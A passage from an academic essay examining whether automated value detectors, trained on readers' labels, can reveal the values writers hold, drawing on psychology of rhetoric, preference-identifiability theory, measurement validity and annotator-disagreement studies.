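Sceptics can grant that detectors read texts well. They object to the further step from a text to its writer. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers train detectors on labels that readers have given to texts, or test them against such labels.
2. Those readers see only the text.
3. What people write depends on their audience, on convention and on how they want to appear, and not just on their own values.
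4. The text does not reveal how much each of these influences contributed.

A label can therefore be accurate about the text and wrong about the person. How often this happens depends largely on the third premise. Labels will be right about most writers if audience and convention change only a few words, and will reveal less the more these influences determine what people say. Psychologists studied these influences long before anyone built a detector, and their results support the sceptics more on some points than on others.

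### What readers' labels record

Few people dispute the first two premises. The ValueEval crowdworkers labelled arguments written by strangers, and researchers judge even prompted models such as GPT-4o by how closely their output matches those labels.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) argue in *STONIC* that recognising a value is not the same as preferring it. To study the values that language models themselves display, they gave 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations and had each one rate possible responses separately, choose between pairs of responses, and write its own answer. For the 17 configurations with complete results, they ranked the ten Schwartz values by each method. The median correlation was 0.73 between the rankings from ratings and from choices, but only 0.43 between those from ratings and from free answers. Language models are not people and may hold no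 values at all, so these figures don't measure how far people's writing departs from their priorities. They do show that free text can give a different value profile from a direct question, even when the situations are identical.

### Values without ready reasons

People's arguments reveal most about their values when people know why they hold those values and can explain it. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested whether people can do this. A truism is a belief that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have little reason to prepare a defence of it.

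In their first experiment, Maio and Olson asked people to analyse their reasons for particular values, and the exercise changed how they rated those values. This suggests that participants were working out their reasons for the first time, because recalling reasons they already had should have left their ratings about the same. The second experiment supported this explanation, because ratings changed only when the researchers had not given participants supporting reasons beforehand. In the third, analysing reasons also made the ratings worse at predicting people's attitudes on related issues, but only among high self-monitors, who readily adjust their behaviour to the company they are in.

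People may still care about their values when detected labels don't reveal them. According to Frost (2006), in *The Use of Social Values*, Maio and Olson trace the importance of values to strong feelings and to memories of having acted on them. But an argument may mention neither. Suppose an AI system asks the user who blocks out Fridays to explain why. The user may come up with a sensible paragraph about work-life balance on the spot, and a detector may label it correctly, even though the real reason is a childhood of Friday dinners that the user didn't think to mention.

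Improvised reasons can still affect people's attitudes and behavior. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that people who had first built up reasons for equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (2001), participants who thought about their reasons for equality later treated others more equally than participants who had only received a reminder of the value. Writing an argument may therefore bring a person's values closer to what they wrote. A system that asks users for their reasons may also change the values it is trying to measure.

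### Reasons that follow the verdict

A writer may also reach a verdict by intuition and construct reasons for it afterwards. Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that moral judgement usually happens in this order. Haidt and two colleagues had earlier named an extreme case "moral dumbfounding", which they defined as the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons" (quoted in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*).

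Someone might oppose whaling on the grounds that it threatens endangered species, and a reader might label the argument universalism–nature. Suppose the writer then learns that the species in question is thriving, but opposes whaling as firmly as before. The label described the argument correctly, but the writer's opposition can't have depended on protecting species. A detector can't test for this on a finished text, because the test requires taking the stated reason away and seeing whether the writer's position changes.

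Haidt's theory does not establish the sceptical conclusion by itself, because a reason that comes after a verdict may still name the right value. If a person's disgust at whaling comes from a deep concern for animals, and they later write about animals, their argument still reflects what they value. Fine (2006) also disputes the theory in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, arguing that reasoning can interrupt automatic judgements and that some of those judgements may have become automatic through earlier reflection.

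The sceptic therefore needs evidence that people choose their reasons on some basis other than their own priorities, such as what will persuade others. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that human reasoning serves mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others make. A person reasoning to convince others will look for the value that best supports their position, even if another value matters more to them.

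Kristiansen and Zanna (1994), in *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes*, review experiments on how people use values to justify their attitudes. In their 1988 study, students gave their views on abortion and on allowing nuclear weapons in Canada, and ranked 18 values by importance in their own lives and by relevance to each issue. Supporters of nuclear weapons considered national security more relevant than opponents did, and supporters of abortion on demand considered freedom more relevant. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for how important the values were to each student, so people on opposite sides seem to select values that suit their case.

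In a later study by Kristiansen and Matheson, which the review also describes, students who favoured nuclear weapons ranked national security as more relevant to the issue than peace, but gave the two values equal importance as guiding principles in their own lives. A program could correctly detect more appeals to security than to peace in their arguments, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the students valued security more.

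The most direct evidence comes from Dickinson's 1991 experiment. Undergraduates filled in value surveys, recommended how wages for seven jobs should change to make pay fair, and justified their recommendations in writing. The recommendations reflected the students' values, as those who proposed more equal pay valued equality more and a comfortable life less. But according to Kristiansen and Zanna's summary, the values in the written justifications were largely independent of the students' own priorities. The students instead used stock phrases from public debate about wages.

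This is one study of students on one topic, and Dickinson did not report how the cited values related to the recommendations. Still, the study's method is close to what value detectors do. Even if a perfect detector had labelled every justification correctly, we would have learned little from the labels about the students' values.

### Writing for an audience

Writers can also support a position with values that matter to the people who oppose it, which psychologists call *moral reframing*. An American who wants liberals to accept high military spending might argue that the armed forces help poor recruits get ahead. A reader would rightly find a concern for equality in that argument, though the writer might care only about military strength.

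Many experiments have found that reframed messages persuade better than ordinary ones, though several have found no benefit. A sceptic can ask whether people use the technique. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) describes two earlier studies in which researchers asked people to write a short argument that would win over political opponents. Liberals wrote to conservatives in support of same-sex marriage, and conservatives wrote to liberals in support of making English the official language of the United States. Fewer than 10 per cent appealed to values typical of the other side, while at least 70 per cent in each study appealed to values typical of their own.

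This result counts against the sceptic, because even when the task was to persuade opponents, most people wrote in their own side's terms, so readers could learn something about them from their arguments. It is less clear what readers could learn, because the researchers sorted values by political camp and not by each writer's priorities. A liberal who defends same-sex marriage by appealing to equality may care deeply about equality, or may be repeating the usual liberal argument, as Dickinson's students repeated the usual arguments about wages.

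But many people are willing to use a reframed message when someone gives it to them. In a follow-up to the same studies, 171 liberals and 105 conservatives each compared two prepared texts. Sixty-four per cent of the liberals and 85 per cent of the conservatives judged the reframed text more persuasive for the other side. Of those who did, 80 per cent of the liberals and 94 per cent of the conservatives said they would use it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla then tested this directly with 249 American liberals, who imagined that they worked for an environmental organisation and had to open a workshop for conservative neighbours. Given a choice between a message in liberal terms and a nearly identical one in conservative terms, 73 per cent chose the conservative one. They tended to cite its effectiveness, while those who refused tended to cite being true to their own beliefs.

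A detector applied to the chosen messages would attribute conservative values to almost three-quarters of a group of liberals. In the writing studies, ordinary people writing unaided rarely adopted an opponent's values. Although the choice of messages was hypothetical, the contrast suggests that labels are most likely to mislead about people who can pick from prepared messages. This group presumably includes politicians with speechwriters and campaigners with tested slogans. The legislator who defends sanctions belongs to it, but the user who types a quick instruction about Fridays probably doesn't.

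### The same choices from different values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't infer what a person values from behaviour alone either, even if the observer knows exactly what that person would do in every situation.

They describe a person with two unknowns. The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. The observer sees only the resulting *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if

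p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is simply to choose a planner that produces that policy no matter what the reward function is. A person with that planner acts from fixed habit, so nothing they do is evidence of what they want.

Less extreme pairs also cause problems. Suppose the user with the AI calendar receives requests for evening meetings, and declining always has a reward of 0.

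| Request from | What the user does | Reward for accepting, if the user values achievement | Reward for accepting, if the user values family evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Accepts | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Client | Accepts | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Colleague | Declines | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The user who values achievement has a rational planner, which always takes the option with the higher reward. The user who values family evenings has a planner that does the same, except that it accepts any request from someone with power over the user's job. Both users accept the first two requests and decline the third. But if they ask the system to handle these requests according to what they really want, it should accept the manager's meeting for the user who values achievement and decline it for the user who values family evenings.

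The system could look for a case where the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as a request from a manager who has just resigned. Tests like the Deep Value Benchmark similarly use new choices to separate explanations that fit the earlier choices. A new choice can rule out a particular explanation but not every rival, since someone can always propose a new planner that fits that choice too.

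Scientists who face many explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because each adds only a few instructions to the policy:

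- a planner that acts from fixed habit, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always picks the worst option, with those rewards made negative.

A realistic account is longer, since it has to specify which biases the person has, how strong they are and when they operate. Simplicity therefore favours the absurd accounts. It also can't distinguish a realistic account from its mirror image. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

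−p(−R) = p(R).

Whatever a person actually values, we can explain their behavior almost as simply by assuming that they want the opposite and always fail to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are more complex, and they give informal arguments for this. Their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because a sufficiently strange one could give any chosen pair a short description.

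The same reasoning applies to writing, which is a kind of behaviour. Here the planner is whatever turns a person's values into words. One legislator defends sanctions because she cares about citizens' security and says what she thinks. Another wants to protect a local industry from foreign competition and says whatever will sound best. The two may write identical sentences. Anyone who treats a detected label as a value the writer holds is assuming, usually without noticing, that the writer says what she thinks, as the first legislator does.

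### Naming the assumptions

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) proposes a way to make such assumptions visible. Anyone who measures something unobservable, called a construct, should name it, name its observable proxy, and state and test the assumptions that link the two. Jacobs and Wallach call this link a *measurement model*. The simplest measurement model for socioeconomic status, for example, assumes that status equals income, so it underestimates the status of an artist with great wealth and a low income.

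Their method, when applied to a value detector, gives a different list of assumptions for each target, even though the proxy is always the same predicted label.

| Construct | What the label must assume |
|---|---|
| Expressed value | The program reproduces readers' labels on this kind of text, and those readers resemble the ones of interest |
| Held value | All of the above; people write about values in proportion to how much they care about them; audience and convention don't distort this |
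| What an overseer would want in a new case | All of the above; the writer speaks for the overseer; the value is enough to decide the new case |

Detection competitions test only the first row. For the values a writer holds, the labels' agreement with readers is closer to what Jacobs and Wallach call *face validity*, meaning that the measurements look plausible. They consider this necessary but weak evidence, and it is especially weak here because a writer who adopts a value for effect is trying to convince readers that they hold it.

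One of their examples shows how a reasonable proxy can go wrong. Some American health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that people with greater needs cost more. But costs also depend on access to care. Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with the same needs, and they made up only 18 per cent of the patients one such program selected. The values people express in writing are a similarly flawed proxy, because they depend on what people have had occasion to write about as well as how much they care about it. A user who never mentions family in messages to an AI system may be devoted to their family and see no reason to discuss it.

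Self-presentation is a systematic error, so collecting more data does not remove it. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging the reports would exaggerate the difference between them. For texts, a simple model is

score = held value + effect of the audience + random error.

Two politicians might care equally about tradition, at 0.3 on some scale. One speaks mostly to church groups, which adds 0.4 to the measured score, and the other mostly to students, which subtracts 0.2. After several hundred speeches, their average scores will be close to 0.7 and 0.1, and the whole difference will come from their audiences. A researcher could try to correct for this by comparing speeches that the same politician gave to different audiences.

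Checking one detector against another won't expose such an error if both share it. Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach note that scores for the risk of reoffending will tend to agree if they rely on arrest records, but all of them will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Detectors also sometimes label the same text differently. When Chetvergov and colleagues ran several on the same answers from language models, the value model behind GPV and a DeBERTa classifier chose the same leading value only about 31 per cent of the time. They differ partly because one measures support for a value and the other only its presence, which is another reason to state what a score is meant to measure.

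### Replies to the sceptic

Defenders of detection can answer that insincere arguments still carry information. This denies the third premise in its strong form, that audience and convention determine most of what people write. Suppose that half of all legislators care about tradition. Those who do appeal to it in 60 per cent of their speeches, and those who don't, in 30 per cent. After one appeal to tradition, the probability that the speaker cares about it rises from 50 to 67 per cent:

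0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67.

A detector can therefore be useful even if many appeals are insincere. The writing studies support this reply, since most people stayed with their own side's values even when they had a reason not to. So does Kristiansen and Matheson's study, in which students tended to regard the value they ranked higher as more relevant to the issue. Dickinson's results count against it, because the two percentages must have been nearly equal in that study, and a reader would therefore learn nothing from an appeal to a value. Correlations between text scores and questionnaires are the obvious way to find out which case is typical.

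Another reply is that people routinely infer one another's values well enough to choose friends, run businesses and buy presents. Defenders who make this reply deny the second premise, because readers interpret a text using a lifetime's knowledge of how people behave and why. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge each other's preferences and lapses of reason, and that these judgements often agree. But judgements can agree and still be wrong, and everyday success depends on much that a crowdworker never sees, such as tone of voice, shared history and what the person did next. The reply therefore gives little support to a label on one anonymous paragraph. It gives much more support to inferences by a system that has handled a user's calendar for a year and has a record of which of its decisions the user reversed.

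The reply to the formal argument denies the fourth premise. A text or a choice may not reveal its own causes, but shared assumptions about human reasoning can rule out most of the possible causes. For example, we don't assume that our neighbours want the opposite of everything they pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend this solution. They argue that because people can read one another, people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People can supply these assumptions even though they can't be inferred from observed behaviour. A language model may have learned many of them from novels, letters and advice columns, in which people often explain why others act as they do.

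This reply does not refute the theorem, but it makes the absurd pairs much less worrying. It helps less with realistic pairs. Most people would agree that some employees accept evening meetings out of ambition and others out of fear, so the shared assumptions allow both readings of the calendar. People also only partly share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and other experiments in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. They conclude that an interpretation of someone's values also contains information about the interpreter's culture and history.

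## The case that a text has no single correct value label

The competition organisers and the sceptics both assume that a text has correct labels, but they disagree about what those labels reveal about its writer. A third group of researchers rejects the assumption. One of the ValueEval arguments supports a multi-party political system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator linked this to universalism, another to achievement and personal security. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) suggest that the first may have thought more parties would give everyone an equal chance, and the second that they would solve problems more effectively and so make citizens safer. Neither annotator misunderstood the argument, but the ValueEval organisers merged such answers into one set of labels, and a program lost marks for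 choosing a label that the merged set left out.

### Disagreement as information

*Perspectivism* is the view that the right label can depend on who is reading, so researchers should study disagreement among annotators instead of averaging it away. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivists, who collect several readings of each text, from strong perspectivists, who also build models that output several readings.

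Both forms still allow that some labels are mistakes, such as those from an annotator who misunderstands the instructions or stops paying attention. Consistency helps to tell mistakes from real differences between readers, since someone who finds humility in a post today and again next month is reliable even if nobody else finds it there.

For a strong perspectivist, a value detector should take a text and a reader and return the labels that reader would give, whereas a conventional detector takes only the text. Suppose two out of three readers find the value of societal security in an article. A detector that assigns that label gets a perfect score against the majority, but it is wrong about one reader in three.

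### A thousand readers

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) tested this view on the 19 Schwartz values. The researchers recruited 281 American users of X and collected posts from their feeds with a browser extension. GPT-4o removed posts that were incomprehensible or unsuitable for the workplace and gave the rest rough value ratings, which the researchers used to include more posts about rare values. Another 1,079 Americans then rated 30 posts each, covering 5,211 posts with a median of six raters per post.

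The raters scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. To save time, they started with broad groups of values and scored narrower ones only within the groups they had found in the post. Before scoring, they practised on four invented posts with clear answers and could not continue until they answered correctly. They then took a test on four more posts, and anyone who got fewer than two right had to stop.

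This training makes it less likely that people disagreed because they did not know what the values meant. But the test was easy to pass. It covered only two values, self-direction–action and face, and if each post needed only a yes-or-no answer, someone guessing at random would have had about a 69 per cent chance of passing.

Raters mostly agreed about some posts. For one post saying that not all disabilities are visible, all the raters found universalism–concern and none found tradition. They disagreed about humility because some read the post as a reminder to be humble when judging other people.

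Epstein and colleagues measured agreement by treating each person's ratings of a post as a list of 19 scores and calculating the rank correlation between lists. The table gives the averages for 1,496 posts kept out of training.

| One person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
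| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| The personalised model | 0.334 |

They took 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each, kept the 600 on which raters agreed most, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the average ratings. Its predictions agreed with individual raters' scores about as well as the average score from eight or more other people did.

### Predicting a particular reader

The personalised model also needs information about the reader. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value. Epstein and colleagues subtracted the average rating for each combination, leaving only the differences between people. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. Twenty-five patterns, out of a possible 50 for a group of 51 people, accounted for 86 per cent of the disagreement,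 so these readers did not fall into a few simple types.

The researchers took the combination of post and value that contributed most to each pattern and turned it into a question. Two of the questions were how much the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects stimulation and how much it reflects hedonism. All 1,079 raters answered the 25 questions.

A *random forest* for each value then combined these answers with the fine-tuned model's ratings of the post. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 500, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, a tree for humility might predict a rating of 4 if the fine-tuned model rated the post at least 2 for humility and this reader rated the holiday plates above 3 for hedonism.

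Personalisation changed the predictions for humility most, by an average of 0.77 points, although none of the 25 questions is about humility. The forests must have used raters' answers about other values to predict how they read humility. The improvement was greater for men and for Republicans than for other raters.

Most of the progress came from learning what readers have in common, since fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.129 and personalisation added only 0.040. Some of that 0.040 may come from extra training data rather than from knowing the reader, because the forests learned from ratings of about 3,000 posts and the fine-tuned model from only 600. Training a forest without readers' answers to the 25 questions would separate the two effects, but Epstein and colleagues compare the forests only with the fine-tuned model. They also tested the forests on new posts but only on people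 whose other ratings were in the training data, so the forests might do worse for someone who has answered only the 25 questions.

### What a correlation of 0.201 means

Epstein and colleagues call their statistic "extremely conservative". Most ratings are zero, so a small difference can change the ranking a lot. In the invented cases below, two people rate the same post and give zero to every value not listed.

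| Person A's ratings | Person B's ratings | Identical ratings | Average difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring 1 | Humility 1 | 17 of 19 | 0.11 points | −0.06 |
| Caring 1, humility 1 | Caring 1, tolerance 1 | 17 of 19 | 0.11 points | 0.44 |
| Caring 6 | Caring 1 | 18 of 19 | 0.26 points | 1.00 |
| All zeros | All zeros | 19 of 19 | 0 points | Undefined |

In the first row, the two people gave the same rating to 17 values, but the correlation is slightly negative. In the last row, they agree completely, but a list of equal scores has no ranking, so Epstein and colleagues had to leave such pairs out. Both effects make people seem to agree less than they do. The correlation can also overstate agreement. In the third row, it is perfect even though one person finds caring very strongly expressed and the other barely sees it.

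The researchers therefore also report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the consensus in points on the 0–6 scale. It was 1.113 for single raters and 0.763 for the fine-tuned model. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the researchers compared each rater with the average of the other raters but compared the model with the rounded average of all raters.

Zeros affect the error measure too, so an error of about one point may not indicate much better agreement than a correlation of 0.201. If people rarely find a value in any post, they have little room to disagree about it. Personal security had the smallest error for single raters, 0.414, and very low ratings. Humility had one of the largest errors, 1.620, and much higher ratings. The errors therefore don't show that personal security is less subjective than humility.

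A smaller error also does not mean the model reads posts better than people do. Suppose four people give a post 0 for humility and two give it 3, so the average is 1. Each person who gave 0 is 1.2 points from the average of the other five, and each person who gave 3 is 2.4 points away, so the mean error for people is 1.6. A model that answers 1 has no error, although nobody gave that answer.

Nor does low agreement prove that there are several correct readings. Imagine that every rater perceives the same true order of values but adds some random error of their own. A model that knew the true order would then have a correlation with each rater of roughly the square root of the correlation between two raters:

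√0.201 ≈ 0.45.

A model that always gave the correct label would agree with people more than they agree with one another, because it would not make their random errors. Both the fine-tuned and the personalised models scored below 0.45, so their lead over human raters is compatible with a single correct answer. The improvement from personalisation is better evidence for the perspectivist view, to the extent that it comes from the 25 questionnaire answers, because nobody can predict random errors from those answers.

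### Readers who see their own values

Epstein and colleagues also examined whether people's own values influence what they find in a post. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value predicted how they rated posts for it. The eight were achievement, stimulation, and two kinds each of power, self-direction and security. If the researchers used the conventional threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about one such result among the 19 values. The researchers suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. However, they don't explain how they measured the raters' values, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

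None of the eight values is about the welfare of others. This may be because nearly everyone considers kindness and fairness important, so raters differ too little on them for the effect to show. Raters' politics also made a difference, with Republicans more likely than others to find hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, humility and concern for nature in a post.

*That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect when 57 people judged YouTube comments about six celebrities in public controversies. A questionnaire divided the annotators into two groups, one of which cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Both groups gave the comments an average of 2.03 on a scale from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable), but they differed on individual celebrities. The group that cared more about those values was harsher on comments about Ellen DeGeneres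 (2.27 against 2.05) and milder on comments about Lizzo (2.59 against 2.72).

If people project their own values onto a text, a model trained on their labels will learn those projections too. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) reports that its annotators were more liberal than the average American and came from wealthier families. A model trained on their labels may interpret Reddit comments as such people do, even when conservatives wrote them.

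The leanings of several readers partly cancel out, but a single model's leaning is a systematic error that affects every text in the same way. Even a model without fine-tuning for the task may have a leaning from its general training. Researchers could test for projection by measuring which values a model favours in its own answers and checking whether it finds those values more often in other people's texts. Epstein and colleagues ran this kind of test, but only on people.

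### How the task changes agreement

Other studies report both much higher and much lower agreement than Epstein and colleagues do. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and had to choose the most prominent of ten Schwartz values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people marked which values were present in 240 texts written by GPT-4o. For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three people judged whether suggested values, rights and duties were relevant to a situation.

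| Study | What the annotators judged | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Whether each value is present | Not given | 0.81 |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Which of ten values is most prominent | 62.4% | 0.58 |
| Lo and colleagues | Whether a comment attacks or defends a celebrity, or is neutral | Not given | 0.50 |
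| Lo and colleagues | How acceptable the comment is | Not given | 0.22 |
| *Value Kaleidoscope* | Whether a suggested value, right or duty is relevant | 90.3% | 0.07 |

The last study has the highest raw agreement in the table and the lowest corrected agreement. It used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. If they had two options, the agreement expected by chance must have been about 89.5 per cent, because

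(0.903 − 0.8954) / (1 − 0.8954) ≈ 0.073.

Chance agreement could be that high only if one of the two answers made up about 5 or 6 per cent of the total. The annotators nearly always chose the other answer, so there were few cases that could show whether they agreed on the rarer one. Some researchers therefore report an adjusted kappa, which for two options is twice the raw agreement minus one. Here it would be 0.81, so the same judgements can look almost random or highly consistent depending on which kappa is reported.

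Most values are absent from most texts, so this problem is common. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also reports it for annotation in other research areas. In four studies where fewer than 14 per cent of labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85 per cent but Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45.

Forcing annotators to choose one label avoids the problem, because "absent" is no longer the usual answer. With ten values, chance agreement was only about 10 per cent in the Russian study. But a forced choice can also create disagreement. Two annotators may both find tradition and conformity in a text and differ only over which is more prominent. Two language models had already assigned the same label to each text. At least one of the two annotators chose that label for 95 per cent of the texts, but both chose it for only 61 per cent.

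Fewer labels also make agreement easier. In *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions, agreement rose to 63.62 per cent when the researchers merged five kinds of sensitive question into one. If a detector used only the four higher-order groups of Schwartz values, one annotator could choose caring and another universalism–concern, and they would count as agreeing because both values are in the same group. Researchers can also ask for comparisons. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), Borenstein, Arora and colleagues had people rank three sentences by how strongly they expressed a given value, so nobody had to decide how strongly a sentence must express it to count.

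Training does not always make annotators agree. Trager and colleagues gave 27 students two months of lectures, discussion and practice, then chose the five best, partly for how well they agreed with others. Agreement was still low on most moral categories, at least before adjusting for how rare the categories were. The researchers had also told the students not to ignore their own beliefs to match one another, because they feared that too much pressure to agree would hide real variation. A research team can get high agreement by teaching everyone the same conventions, but the labels then show how people read after learning those conventions.

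The choice of texts also affects agreement. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) reports high kappas for about half its topics, possibly because those topics were openly moral. The high agreement in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* may be partly due to its use of model-written texts, which could be less ambiguous than posts by strangers.

Agreement on particular values also varies between studies. Homayounirad and colleagues found substantial agreement among four ValueEval annotators on benevolence–dependability, the highest for any of the eight values they examined. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, the same value had one of the largest errors. Readers may therefore agree about a value in one kind of text and dispute it in another.

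Researchers can derive different "correct" labels from the same ratings. Trager and colleagues used a majority vote. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) counted a moral category as present if at least one annotator had found it. If one of three people finds loyalty in a comment, loyalty is absent under the first rule and present under the second.

### A vague question or a real difference

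Critics of perspectivism can reply that low agreement only shows that researchers asked a vague question. People can disagree about whether a room is "big" even though the room has only one size. On this view, better instructions would remove most disagreement about values, and careful annotators would remove much of the rest.

Some evidence that a text has no single correct value label comes from two raters' responses to a post in Epstein and colleagues' data, which warned of a solar storm. One rater praised the writer for sharing important information, which points to caring. The other wrote about the beauty of the northern lights, which points to humility or a love of nature. The first rater judged the act of posting, while the second judged the event the post described. Instructions that specified which to rate might have resolved the difference.

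Disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because annotators also disagree in tasks that researchers regard as objective (*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, 2026). A better test is whether a person's readings follow a stable pattern. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, looked for such patterns in 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. An ordinary BERT model predicted individual annotators' labels with an average F1 of 0.626. Adding adjustable parameters for each annotator raised this to 0.728, with the largest improvements for authority and purity.

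A simpler version, which reached 0.668, had only three numbers per annotator for each concern, one for each possible label: the virtue, the corresponding vice, or neither. The model did about equally well when Ren and colleagues replaced these numbers with how often each annotator used each label. Part of what looks like a moral perspective may therefore be a habit, such as a general reluctance to call anything moral. The fuller version scored six points higher than the simple one, which suggests that annotators also differ in which tweets they consider moral.

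Homayounirad and colleagues had less success when they trained models to imitate four ValueEval annotators and checked whether the models disagreed about the same arguments as the people did. The best of these methods had an F1 of 0.36, worse than the 0.51 for random guessing. A model trained directly to recognise disputed arguments, without knowing who the annotators were, reached 0.80. Something in the arguments themselves must therefore make disagreement likely, such as an ambiguous phrase or a reason that could serve several values. The models of individual annotators may have failed because their errors created false disagreements and hid real ones. Homayounirad and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate differences of interpretation from noise.

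The evidence that readers project their own values is harder for the critic to dismiss, since carelessness would not make ambitious people see more ambition in a text. But a vaguer question gives readers more room to project. Researchers could find out how much projection and vagueness each contribute by giving the same people clearer instructions and asking them again a few weeks later. Any differences that remained would not be due to slips or misunderstandings of the task. Epstein and colleagues report no such retest.

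Even stable differences between readers would not show that every reading is valid. Someone who sees ambition everywhere may be consistent and still misread people. Perspectivists also need to show that the text leaves the particular question open. Their case is good for the multi-party argument, where each label rests on a sensible interpretation, but much weaker for a label that follows only from the reader's temperament. The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the view, in which many labels have a clear answer, like the absence of tradition from the post about disabilities, and others depend on the reader.

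### A reader's label and a writer's values

Predicting a reader's labels more accurately brings a system no closer to the values the writer holds. Suppose an employee asks for a place on a training course because she is afraid of losing her job. Her manager, who values achievement highly, takes the request as a sign of ambition. A perfect model of the manager would label the request achievement, repeating his mistake about her. Copying his projections more closely would make the model less informative about her values.

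Epstein and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They asked people what posts expressed, and one of their proposed uses, ranking a user's feed by the values the user sees in it, needs only the reader's view. A system that carries out instructions needs the writer's view. When the user who blocks out Fridays writes to it, the reader and the writer are the same person, but a model of that user as a reader may still not be enough. It has learned how the user interprets other people's posts, and the user's reasons for keeping Fridays free may never have influenced any of those ratings.

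## Whether the value inventories measure the same thing everywhere

The categories that a detector assigns to a text, such as "tradition" or "achievement", come from a questionnaire. If people in Ghana and Germany understand the questionnaire differently, a detector built on its categories has the same problem, however accurately it classifies text. Unclear categories may also explain some of the disagreement among annotators. Psychologists have given versions of the Schwartz questionnaires to hundreds of thousands of people, so the categories are much better understood than the detectors.

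### Two ways to test the circle

Schwartz's theory predicts how values correlate. For example, people who care a lot about stimulation should tend to care about hedonism too, and less about security. *Multidimensional scaling* turns these correlations into a map on which each value is a point, with values that correlate positively across people placed close together and those that correlate negatively placed far apart. If the theory is right, the points form a circle in the predicted order. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes how Schwartz and Bilsky first found the circle this way, using an older list of values.

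*Confirmatory factor analysis* starts from the theory instead. The researcher specifies which items measure which value, and a program compares the correlations this would produce with those in the data. Several indices summarise how closely the two match. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect match, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. RMSEA measures the remaining error and should be below about 0.08.

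The two methods can give different results for the same answers. The European Social Survey, which interviews people in many countries every two years, measures the ten original values with a 21-item questionnaire. *Bringing values back in* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) analysed the survey's first round, with 39,596 people in 20 countries. Maps had separated all ten values in 15 of the countries, but factor analysis could separate only five to eight, depending on the country. The paper suggests that maps reflect differences between items, while factor analysis relies on what items share and is therefore weakened more when a value has only two items.

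Across the 20 countries, the researchers had to merge 61 pairs of values that factor analysis could not separate. Even these failures supported the circle, because 59 of the pairs were neighbours on it. Only about ten of the 45 possible pairs are neighbours, so merging at random would have produced about 14 neighbouring pairs.

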